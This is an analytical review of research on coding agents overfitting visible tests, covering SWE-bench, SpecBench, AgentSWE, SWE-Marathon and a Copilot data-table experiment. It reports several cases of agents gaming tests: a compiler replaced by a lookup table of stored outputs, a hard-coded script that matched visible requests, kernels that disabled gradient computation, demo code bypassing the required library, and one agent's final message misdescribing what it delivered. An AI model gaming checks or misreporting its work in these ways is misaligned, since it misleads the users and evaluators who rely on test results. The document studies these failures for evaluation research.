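An invalid test gets no reward, and failing to submit a usable test brings a penalty of 0.2. The reward for a valid test is 0.2 if its balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8, and 1 if it is perfect. For example, a test that passes every correct patch but catches only half of the wrong ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, so its reward is 0.2. This encourages the model to write tests that do more than pass on the reference fix. All the training was on Python, and the agent wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust issues but only 2.4% of Java issues.

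The researchers also trained the repair agent, with a separate reward. The two trained agents resolved 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified, 11.4 points more than the original repair agent without tests. Most of this gain came from training the repair agent, which resolved 68.3% with its first patch, before receiving any test feedback. The tests added the other 4.3 points.

*ExecCritic* acknowledges that even those 4.3 points required extra computation to write tests and revise patches. In the 120 episodes that went on to revision, the repair agent needed only 13 more turns on average, but the test agent also made 40 model calls in each of the paper's two detailed case studies. *ExecCritic* doesn't test how well the trained repair agent would do if it used the same computation to write additional independent patches. It therefore leaves open whether an agent that already writes good first patches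 gains more from a well-made test or from another attempt.

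## How often does code pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones?

On issues and feature requests from real repositories, about a fifth to a half of the patches that pass an agent's visible tests fail the hidden ones. The rate depends on the agent, the difficulty of the tasks, and the quality of both sets of tests. When Ahmed and colleagues had models revise patches until they passed a generated test, the rate went up, although the revisions also fixed a few more issues. These figures are rough because hidden tests are often wrong too, rejecting some correct patches and accepting some incorrect ones.

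### Overfitting before coding agents

Smith and colleagues measured overfitting on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. Each program had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that the researchers generated, mostly automatically, to run every branch of the instructor's solution. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, then repaired the programs using the instructor's tests as the visible suite. The median patch from each tool passed all the visible tests but only 75% of the hidden ones.

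Patches overfit more when the repair tools had fewer visible tests. They also did much worse when the two test suites were swapped, with the generated tests used for repair and the instructor's tests for evaluation. The students overfit as well, although they had seen only how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed.

Language models can write wrong programs that pass the visible tests, even though they can read the assignment and the repair tools couldn't. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew programs from a model until one passed HumanEval's own tests, then judged it with the larger HumanEval+ suite. The model received no feedback, so it couldn't tailor its programs to the tests. Wrong programs got through because the procedure kept the first program that passed.

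Suppose that each new program for a task is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the visible tests with probability f. The first program to pass is then correct with probability

p / (p + f).

Sampling more programs makes it more likely that one passes the visible tests, but it doesn't change the fraction of passing programs that are correct. Suppose 5% of sampled programs pass the visible tests but are wrong. If a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, 80% of its passing programs are correct. If it writes one 2% of the time, only 29% are.

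Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the visible tests. For some of these models, even unlimited sampling couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The share also grew with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early and kept sampling on the hard ones. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if computing was free.

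### Patches that pass a generated test

Ahmed and colleagues studied 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each issue, an existing repair system called Agentless produced a patch. A test generator called e-Otter++, running on the same model, produced a test from the issue and the original code. The researchers ran the generated test on the patch, then the benchmark's hidden tests. They define

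overfitting rate = patches that pass the generated test but fail a hidden test / patches that pass the generated test.

(The paper's wording suggests dividing by all the issues, but its calculations use this denominator.)

Of Claude's 229 patches that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176 (33.0%). Dividing by all 449 issues would give 11.1% and 12.9%, which makes the two models look much closer than they are, since fewer of GPT-4o's patches passed the generated test. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which measures deliberate cheating on tests, also divides by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed every visible test would otherwise score zero, the best possible result.

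At this stage nobody had revised the patches to fit the e-Otter++ tests, so the 21.8% mostly reflects what the generated tests did not check. Coverage gives some support for this. On average, the generated test ran 95% of the changed lines in patches that also passed the hidden tests, and 90% in patches that failed them.

### What refinement added

The researchers then put the failing patches, 220 of them for Claude, through a refinement loop of up to 15 rounds. In each round, the model read the test's output on the old and new code, decided whether the patch or the test was at fault, and rewrote that one. If the test still didn't fail on the old code and pass on the new, the loop kept the revision only if it raised a score that gave equal weight to failing on the old code, passing on the new code, and covering the changed lines.

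| Model | Patches | Passed the generated test | Of those, failed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newly passing | 22 | 14 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | All after refinement | 251 | 64 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | Newly passing | 22 | 13 | 59.1 |
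| GPT-4o | All after refinement | 198 | 71 | 35.9 |

Eight of Claude's 22 patches that newly passed the generated tests after refinement were correct. One of the eight had already passed the hidden tests before refinement, so the generated test had rejected a good patch. On two other issues, refinement replaced a correct patch with a wrong one. The net gain was five issues (8 − 1 − 2).

Refinement therefore both fixed issues and caused overfitting. It broke only two correct patches in the whole experiment, so at least 12 of the 14 overfitted patches must already have been wrong before refinement. It mostly turned wrong patches that failed a visible test into wrong patches that passed. Anyone relying on the test results would have gained five more fixed issues but lost 12 useful warnings.

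Only patches that had failed their generated test entered the refinement loop, and these must include a large share of the hard issues, where any method will most likely produce a wrong patch. The difference between 63.6% and 21.8% therefore doesn't show that refinement triples overfitting. The experiment also has no group in which the model wrote fresh patches until one passed the same test, which by Stroebl and colleagues' argument would have let through many wrong patches too. Without that group, it can't show that reading a test's output causes more overfitting than selecting patches by the test does. Even when the model couldn't see the test, the rate among newly passing patches stayed above 55%.

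The samples are also small. Claude's 63.6% is based on 22 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 80%. All the issues are in Python, and both models are from early 2025 or earlier.

### When the model had the real tests

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the loop with the benchmark's own tests for each issue in place of the generated ones. The only tests left hidden were regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed the revealed tests, 13 (5.8%) failed regression tests. For GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194 (11.3%).

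These rates are much lower than those with generated tests, but they measure something narrower. A patch that handled only the inputs in the revealed tests and left everything else unchanged would count as a success in this comparison.

Claude resolved 14 more issues when it had the real tests, a benefit the paper describes as modest. (The paper's text puts the total at 243, but its table lists 210.) The small gain may reflect the loop and the models more than the value of correct tests. Claude passed the revealed tests on only about half of the issues, whereas TDFlow, with the same kind of tests, resolved over 90% of the tasks it could run.

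### Rates for models from 2026

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, analysed about 6,000 runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. In some runs, the agent changed code and then ran tests with at least one pass and no failures. The hidden tests failed in about 30% of these runs. The tests the agent ran could include the project's existing tests, which may have nothing to do with the issue.

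The agents kept working after their first passing self-test, so they had a chance to find their mistakes. Qwen3.6-27B issued 18 more commands on average, mostly for further tests and cleanup. But in 80–87% of these runs in mini-SWE-agent, it submitted the same patch it had when the self-test first passed.

To find out whether later edits helped, Yang and colleagues scored the intermediate patches with the hidden tests. For a rule that stops an agent once its tests have passed twice on the same patch, they write the change in the resolution rate as

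ΔQ = −r · u · δ,

where r is the share of runs that the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have gone on to change its patch, and δ is the net number of issues fixed per changed patch. For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, u was 40% and δ was 0.08, so 100 changed patches meant about eight more issues fixed than broken. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was −0.18. Its later edits broke more patches than they fixed, and it would have done slightly better by stopping.

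Commercial models don't clearly do better, at least on larger tasks. In *FeatureArc*, agents build a feature in stages. When Claude Opus 5.5 finished a stage with its own tests passing, the code failed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 31.4% of the time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 45.5%.

Much of this comes from earlier mistakes. Across all ten agents, 28.7% of the stages with passing self-tests were wrong when the previous stage had passed its hidden tests, which is close to Yang and colleagues' 30%. When the previous stage had failed, the rate was 75.5%, because the agents kept building on faulty code. The tasks are also much bigger than a typical SWE-bench issue, with a median of 426 changed source lines per stage. The higher rates therefore don't mean that models have got worse since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the tasks are too different to tell how much models have improved.

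In *FeatureArc*, the first author checked 60 cases where an agent's own tests addressed every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the agent had a basis for knowing the first expectation that its code violated. That expectation was stated explicitly in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14.

The rate can be low when the tasks are small and the specifications are precise, as in Sion and April's experiment, where no program failed the hidden tests.

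### Why the rate varies so much

The same test can produce very different overfitting rates depending on which patches it is run on. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 repository tasks, then ran these tests on 82,579 patches from other agent runs. The patches had not been fitted to the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 85.9% of the wrong patches and accepted 66.8% of the correct ones.

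If a share q of all patches is correct, and a test accepts a share a of the correct patches and a share b of the wrong ones, the overfitting rate is

(1 − q)b / (qa + (1 − q)b).

GPT-5.6 Sol's averages give a = 0.502 and b = 0.114 if every wrong patch that the tests didn't reject counts as accepted. With these values, the overfitting rate is 5% when 80% of the patches are correct, 19% when half are, and 48% when only 20% are. Real tests vary from task to task, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much difficulty alone can change the rate. This effect also helps explain why most of the newly passing patches in Ahmed and colleagues' refinement loop were wrong.

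### When the hidden tests are wrong

Lu and colleagues describe an issue in the web server Caddy, which failed to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. A patch passed a test generated by GPT-5.6 Sol but failed the official tests. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the generated test doesn't check and the issue doesn't specify. Under Ahmed and colleagues' definition, such a patch would count as overfitted even if it did everything the user had asked for.

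Hidden tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) aims to strengthen the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. Its system first finds the code that the reference fix affects and has a model write tests for lines that no test runs. A model then writes "mutants", plausible but wrong variants of the reference fix that pass all the existing tests, and the system adds tests that reject them. Models also check whether any of the new tests are too closely tied to the reference fix, and loosen those that are.

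The system strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original test uses only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it but left out the reference fix's conversion to text, so they would fail if the password were set as a number. Few of the rejected patches had errors this minor, however. In a sample of 100, Yu and colleagues classed 46 as logic errors and 29 as incomplete fixes, such as a patch that repairs one place in the code but misses a related one.

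Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong, and another in which 12.75% of 251 patches examined by hand were wrong but had passed. The higher figure in *SWE-ABS* may come from better tests, but some of its tests may demand more than the issue does. The paper's summary of the request in the Django task doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

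Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for the opposite fault, hidden tests that reject reasonable fixes. They had two models judge whether the hidden tests would pass every reasonable fix a competent developer might write from the issue. On tasks already checked for this fault, the models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. The models also flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the issue.

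To check the judges' flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% now passed. Some of the passing patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can let bad patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

The two kinds of error are of similar size. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower a top-30 agent's score by 14.6 percentage points on average, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser ones would raise scores by 6.6 to 12 points. But the errors don't cancel out, because they affect different patches. If a fifth of the 179 Claude patches that passed both of Ahmed and colleagues' test sets were wrong, the overfitting rate would be about 37% instead of 21.8%. Correcting for overly strict tests would lower it again by an unknown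 amount.

A patch can also pass a sound functional test suite but leave out something the agent was told to do. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gave agents extra constraints, like those a code reviewer might impose, and used a second test suite to check whether the patches met them. Of 644 patches that passed the functional tests, 221 (34.3%) failed the second suite.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, partly addresses this problem by scoring a fixed reference solution on both suites and checking whether the agents' gap is larger. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the gap between the agents' visible and hidden scores was 0.107 larger than the gap for the best-known designs (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was associated with building size, which carries more weight in the hidden set.

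## Does the gap grow with larger tasks and longer search?

Most of the overfitting rates so far come from changes to existing projects. When agents build whole systems from scratch, the gap between visible and hidden test results tends to be wider for larger systems, although size explains only a small part of the variation. Longer search doesn't reliably narrow the gap, and it can replace a partly working program with one that does nothing except pass the visible tests.

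Most of the failures described in the largest study of this gap came from features that worked individually but broke when combined. Few were deliberate, although the study calls the gap "reward hacking".

### Thirty systems from scratch

Zhao and colleagues released SpecBench in May 2026. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and visible tests to run as it works. Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests, which average 93 per task, mostly check whether features work together. The reference version passes both suites, so every task is solvable.

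The SQL database task shows how a program can do well on one suite and badly on the other. In SQL, SELECT picks columns from a table, JOIN matches up rows from two tables, and GROUP BY collects rows that share a value so that the query can count them. Suppose one table lists employees with their department numbers, and another lists departments with their cities. This query counts the employees in each city:

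```sql
SELECT departments.city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.dept = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.city;
```

An agent can write separate code for each feature. Its SELECT code passes a test that reads one table, and its JOIN code passes a test that lists each employee next to a city. Its GROUP BY code passes a test that counts employees by department number, a column of the employees table. In the query above, however, the GROUP BY code can't find the city, because the JOIN code never passed on the columns it added.

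One program that Zhao and colleagues inspected failed on this kind of query. It passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. To fix it, the agent would have to make all the features share a record of which columns exist at each stage of a query. A program can pass every test of an individual feature without such a record.

### Larger tasks and weaker models

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% for nearly every combination of agent and search method. The strongest models tested were GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the newest, so current agents may have smaller gaps.

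Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points (28 in the paper's abstract) for each tenfold increase in the reference version's lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

The trend has an R² of 0.21, so code length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some small systems have features that interact awkwardly, and some large ones divide into independent parts. The trend describes the worst runs. The average gap also rose with size, but the paper gives no rate for it.

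The proposed explanation is that interactions multiply faster than features. A system with 10 features has 45 pairs of features that might have to work together, and one with 20 features has 190. The benchmark's statistics show that the number of visible tests doesn't grow as fast as the number of interactions. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Reference length | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
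|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

Agents on the largest tasks therefore had about a ninth as many visible tests per line of reference code. The wider gap could come from task size, thinner testing, or both, and SpecBench doesn't separate them. Real projects may differ, since a team that writes ten times as much code would normally write more tests too. The largest group also has only eight tasks, including two compilers and two databases, so the type of software may matter as much as its length.

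Weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues ranked models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and found that visible scores were nearly the same for all of them, while hidden scores were lower for weaker models. When every visible score is near 100%, the gap is roughly 100 minus the hidden score, so this result means that stronger models write better software, as expected. But a user couldn't tell from the visible tests which model had done better.

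### Longer search

In these experiments, an outer program repeatedly prompts the coding agent and decides which version of the code the agent should work on next. The study compared three strategies.

- Linear always continues from the latest version and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but it keeps the version with the highest visible score.
- AIDE builds a tree of versions. At each step it picks the most promising one and has the agent write a new draft, fix a bug or make an improvement, so it can abandon a bad approach.

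None of the three was best for every agent. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap at each step of the search. The typical gap never reached zero, and for Codex and Claude Code it grew in the later steps. It should have shrunk if agents were turning brittle early programs into sound ones. The typical gap grew under AIDE and Linear and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The worst tenth of runs had large gaps throughout.

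The gap can also grow while a program improves, as in the median example. These curves are good evidence that more search doesn't reliably remove the gap, but they don't show that users would have been better off stopping early.

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex, working under AIDE, wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Its new program looked up each input in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

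AIDE kept the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, and Autoresearch's rule would have made the same choice. The selection rule would have selected this cheating program even if it were the only one the agent wrote among many honest attempts.

An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix to the SpecBench paper, found a stronger effect of search length. Agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was a kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with that kernel. The share of tasks with a faster kernel exceeded the share with faster training by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100 steps.

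Some of those kernels may have been good, because speeding up a kernel may make no measurable difference to total training time if training spends little time in it. Other changes were exploits, such as turning off the calculation of gradients, which training needs. The researchers also had the model review its own history for signs of gaming whenever the visible score improved. This lowered the rate of visible gains without hidden gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernels, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm-design problems.

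### Agents that build agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) found equally large gaps on a different kind of long task. A coding agent, the builder, has to create an agent from scratch (ten tasks), add features to an existing agent (ten tasks) or improve an existing agent's benchmark score (five tasks). The finished agent then runs on cases, such as a particular PDF to translate. For the first two kinds of task, a model grades each result from 0 to 100 against a rubric based on the written requirement. The third kind uses the benchmark's own scoring.

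In the creation and editing tasks, builders saw two test cases but not the other six, which cover parts of the requirement that the visible ones leave out. One editing submission from DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100 on the visible cases and 28.3 on the hidden ones. Eleven creation runs finished with at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones.

In one of those eleven, Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that answers questions about databases. It wrote a 2,073-line script that never called the language model. The script matched phrases from the two visible requests and ran queries written specifically for those requests. It scored 96 on the visible cases but failed all six hidden ones, usually stopping within a hundredth of a second because it couldn't match the request.

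The optimisation tasks allow a cleaner comparison because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues examined the code and the builders' logs, and judged that the builders had fitted the agent to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 optimisation runs and in 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything. On PinchBench, a set of office and research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added instructions for the visible types of task and used keywords to choose between them. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

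The difference between 13.1 and 1.8 comes partly from overfitting and partly from choosing versions by noisy scores. Each run could submit up to five versions, and the benchmark kept the one with the highest visible score. In 19 of the 25 runs, that version beat the runner-up by at most one solved case. When Wang and colleagues reran the unmodified PinchBench agent, its hidden score had a standard deviation of 20.8 points. The highest of five noisy scores is usually partly luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new cases. The same problem affects any search that keeps its best visible result, even if no version has special-cased anything.

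In one experiment, *AgentSWE* gave the finished agents 2.5 times as long to work on each case, but this doesn't test longer search. None of the agents used all the time. On the ten creation tasks, rebuilt under this limit with a newer DeepSeek model, the agents averaged 70.3 on visible cases and 31.5 on hidden ones.

### Wider visible tests

An obvious remedy is to show the agent some tests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues first added visible tests of this kind, then added more that were about as difficult as the hidden tests, which they left unchanged.

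On the SQL task, adding combinations to the tests cut the gap from 35 to 9 points. On the C compiler task, the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely moved. The researchers conclude that wider tests help when an agent can build the combinations but lacks feedback about them. They suggest that the compiler got worse because the agent was trying to meet conflicting demands on closely connected code.

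That explanation fits the results, but the evidence is thin. The SQL task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points and the whole improvement equals about three tests. The change in the gap also doesn't measure how much the software improved, because harder visible tests can narrow the gap by lowering the visible score, even if the program fails as many hidden tests as before.

Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases on two creation tasks and reported the hidden scores themselves. The table gives the average of three builds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

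| Task | No visible cases | Two visible cases | Four visible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 (0.0) | 34.3 (6.0) | 33.2 (28.8) |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 (7.2) | 33.5 (15.0) | 15.2 (1.8) |

Builders without any visible cases delivered almost nothing that worked, so they need these cases to produce a working agent even though they also overfit them. Going from two cases to four brought no further gain and may have made the slides agent worse, but three builds per condition are too few to be sure. In a separate test, telling builders to invent and run at least six extra cases raised the PDF score from 39.2 to 48.9 and the slides score from 29.6 to 31.2, but both changes are small compared with the variation between builds.

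### Gaming or inability?

An honest oversight can also produce a gap, as in the median example, although the name "reward hacking" implies that the agent exploited the visible tests. The name is still defensible because the formal definition that Zhao and colleagues cite doesn't require intent. It covers any case in which optimising a stand-in for the goal, here the visible tests, leads away from the goal itself, and so it includes the SQL program.

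But the right fix depends on the cause. An agent that cheats needs tighter restrictions or closer monitoring, and perhaps a different reward in training. One that can't make its features work together needs better feedback or a stronger model. Most of the evidence suggests that the second problem is more common.

The case studies in the SpecBench paper also suggest a lack of skill more than deliberate exploitation. The paper sorts programs into genuine solutions, isolated features, missed edge cases and deliberate exploits, and the exploits were rare. It states that the SQL failure was not deliberate. Weaker models produced more programs with isolated features, as one would expect if the cause were a lack of skill.

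Claude's C Compiler is an even clearer case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using a large existing suite of C programs as tests. The compiler's development didn't involve SpecBench, so nobody could have gamed SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler still scored 97.8% on those tests and 83.3% on the hidden ones, a "reward hacking gap" of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from tests with invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The compiler passed over 97% of the tests with valid programs that combine features.

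The existing suite contained only valid programs, so it didn't test how the compiler handled invalid ones. This seems better described as an untested requirement, though Zhao and colleagues present it as evidence that reward hacking also occurs in human-guided work. The gap might have been larger with entirely new tests, because half of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests came from the suite that the compiler already passed. Some agents' compilers, by contrast, didn't work at all and had a gap of zero.

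*AgentSWE* provides a different kind of evidence of inability. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten editing runs, the feedback named a requirement that the agent had violated, and the agent tried to fix the problem, but the final delivery still violated the requirement on the hidden cases. Nine of the ten runs used every submission allowed. In the creation tasks, 58.1% of the hidden runs with a record failed a basic validity check, usually because the delivered agent crashed or ran out of time.

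Some studies inspect the programs themselves. *Countdown-Code* has a second model check for copied test values before counting a program as cheating. This model's agreement with human reviewers ranged from moderate to substantial.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used human review on 145 hard competition problems with sound tests. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI together produced nine programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Four were honest attempts, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and two had hard-coded answers. Each honest attempt failed just one hidden test. Three of Claude Code's other shortcuts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. This is a small number of programs on small problems, but counting all nine as cheats would be misleading.

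In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for gaming in what agents did on very long tasks, instead of inferring it from a gap. They ran 13 combinations of agent and model on 20 tasks, such as rewriting Kubernetes in another programming language, for a total of 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens each. A model read the full record of each run and rated how suspicious it was, on a scale from honest engineering to a deliberate bypass in the submitted work.

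Agents tried to exploit the environment or the tests in 13.8% of runs. No combination solved more than 30% of its tasks, so at least 70% of all runs failed. Even if every attempted exploit happened in a failed run, at least 56% of runs failed without any detected gaming. Agents commonly failed because they checked their own work poorly, declared the task impossible or stopped too early. Before the experiment, Desai and colleagues used a "cheating" agent to find and close loopholes. In environments without this hardening, attempts might be more frequent and would surely succeed more often.

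## Can accurate tests draw an agent away from the rest of the request?

Most of the gaps described so far come from programs that fail a hidden test. A program can also behave correctly and still not be what the user asked for. For example, a user might ask for sorting code that other programs can import and get a web page that correctly sorts its own table.

In a Microsoft experiment, coding agents with an accurate test suite seemed to neglect part of the request in 7 of their 12 runs. They passed nearly every test but put some of the working code in a demo page instead of the library they had to build. The experiment covers only one task, and its design exaggerates the contrast with agents that had no tests.

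### Rebuilding a data table

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table in the web framework Angular, as a library of components that developers could reuse in their own applications. The original table came from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components, and used another framework, React. The agent received the original code, about 5,800 lines, as the specification for how the table should behave. In every run, the instructions asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

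The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a real browser. One test checks that clicking a column header twice sorts the table in descending order. The original table passes all 222. A browser can't open a library by itself, so the tests need a demo application that displays the table.

Copilot ran on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, with three runs of each model under each of these conditions:

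- **No tests.** The agent had to check its work against the original code in its own way.
- **Tests with a cautious prompt.** The agent could run the 222 tests, but the prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests with a looser prompt.** This prompt dropped the warning and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

The execution feedback gave each test's name and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The table's last column shows how many of four data table parts worked in the demo without using the library.

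| Model | Condition | Tests passed in each run | Parts that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, cautious prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, looser prompt | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, cautious prompt | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, looser prompt | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

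Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They wrote their own unit tests, but these missed much of the interactive behaviour. In one run, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided its unit tests were enough, and its library failed 33 of the 222 tests. Newer agents also stop too early. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten agents, including one running Claude Opus 5.5, tended to submit work once their own tests passed. Models asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right only 53% of the time.

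### Did the demo use the library?

A score of 222 means the table in the demo works. To find out whether the library was responsible, Ma and colleagues audited the four parts that must track what the user does: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they looked for the code in the library and checked whether the demo called it.

The researchers audited 48 parts across the 12 runs with access to the tests. For 12 of the parts, the library contained the code but the demo used its own copy. For another eight, only the demo had working code. The researchers counted the remaining 28 as using the library. This count is generous, because any reference from the demo to the relevant library code, apart from a type definition, counted as use.

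They then confirmed the audit by replacing the library function that did the work with one that does nothing and rerunning the tests. If the demo relies on the library, some tests should now fail.

In one GPT-5.5 run and one Claude run, for example, the table passed all 29 resizing tests. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, GPT-5.5's table still passed all 29 because the demo had its own resizing code, while Claude's failed 12. Disabling any of the 12 unused parts left the number of passed tests unchanged, but the number fell for all three of the used parts that the researchers checked.

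A developer who installs such a library doesn't get the demo's sorting code, so they get either no sorting or a version that the 222 tests never ran. That version might still work well. Ma and colleagues could have checked by connecting it to their own demo, as they did for the libraries built without tests, but they scored these runs only through the agents' demos.

The agents' final messages didn't reveal the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing as part of standalone components, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line application file and no library.

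### Two agents and one unused test suite

Claude bypassed its library in two of six runs with access to the tests, both with the looser prompt. GPT-5.5 did so in five of six, including runs with each prompt, and in the remaining run it never used the tests. With so few runs, this isn't firm evidence that the models differ. If they were equally likely to bypass the library, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time.

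The same calculation applies to the prompts, where the counts were two of six runs under the cautious prompt and five of six under the looser one. The looser prompt also changed several instructions at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

In the exceptional run, GPT-5.5 opened the test tool's help page but never ran a test. It worked for about nine minutes and delivered a library that later passed 161 tests, but no demo. Ma and colleagues infer that the problem comes from using the tests, not merely having them available. But this run couldn't have shown the problem as a demo that ignored the library, because the researchers wrote the demo themselves and made it call the library. They acknowledge this in an appendix.

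The agents' notes are some evidence that the tests changed their aims. GPT-5.5 planned "reusable pieces rather than a demo" in a run without tests, but in a run with them it planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the test software). Such notes don't reliably predict the result, though. Claude also wrote about finding the minimum implementation that the tests required, in a run where all four parts used the library.

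Claude's runs also show that an agent can pass the tests without neglecting the library. In four of its six runs with tests, the demo used the library for all four parts and passed all 222 tests. No library built without tests passed more than 189, so the tests probably led to a better version of what was requested in these four runs.

### Why this isn't ordinary overfitting

The special-casing median program gives wrong answers on new inputs, so more tests of the same kind would expose it. But a demo with its own sorting code may sort every table correctly. If the researchers had held back another hundred browser tests, the demo might have passed those too, leaving no gap between visible and hidden test results of the kind SpecBench measures. The agent neglected the requirement to put the behaviour in a reusable library, and browser tests that run through its own demo can't check that.

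The tests were also correct. A proper library connected to a demo would pass all of them, so the agent did not need to bypass the library to pass. Improving the expected outputs would therefore not have helped.

The design rules out wrong tests, but a program can still overfit correct ones, as the median example shows. Ma and colleagues' claim that the design rules out overfitting to a false target is therefore too strong. The experiment had no hidden browser tests, so some demos may also have failed on behaviour that the 222 tests didn't cover.

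### How much of the contrast comes from the design?

The agents without tests delivered no demo that the browser tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each of the six libraries. They designed these demos to call the libraries, so only the runs with tests could produce a demo that ignored its library. One of the researchers' demos also raised a score by supplying navigation that the library lacked, and removing that navigation lowered the score from 170 to 148.

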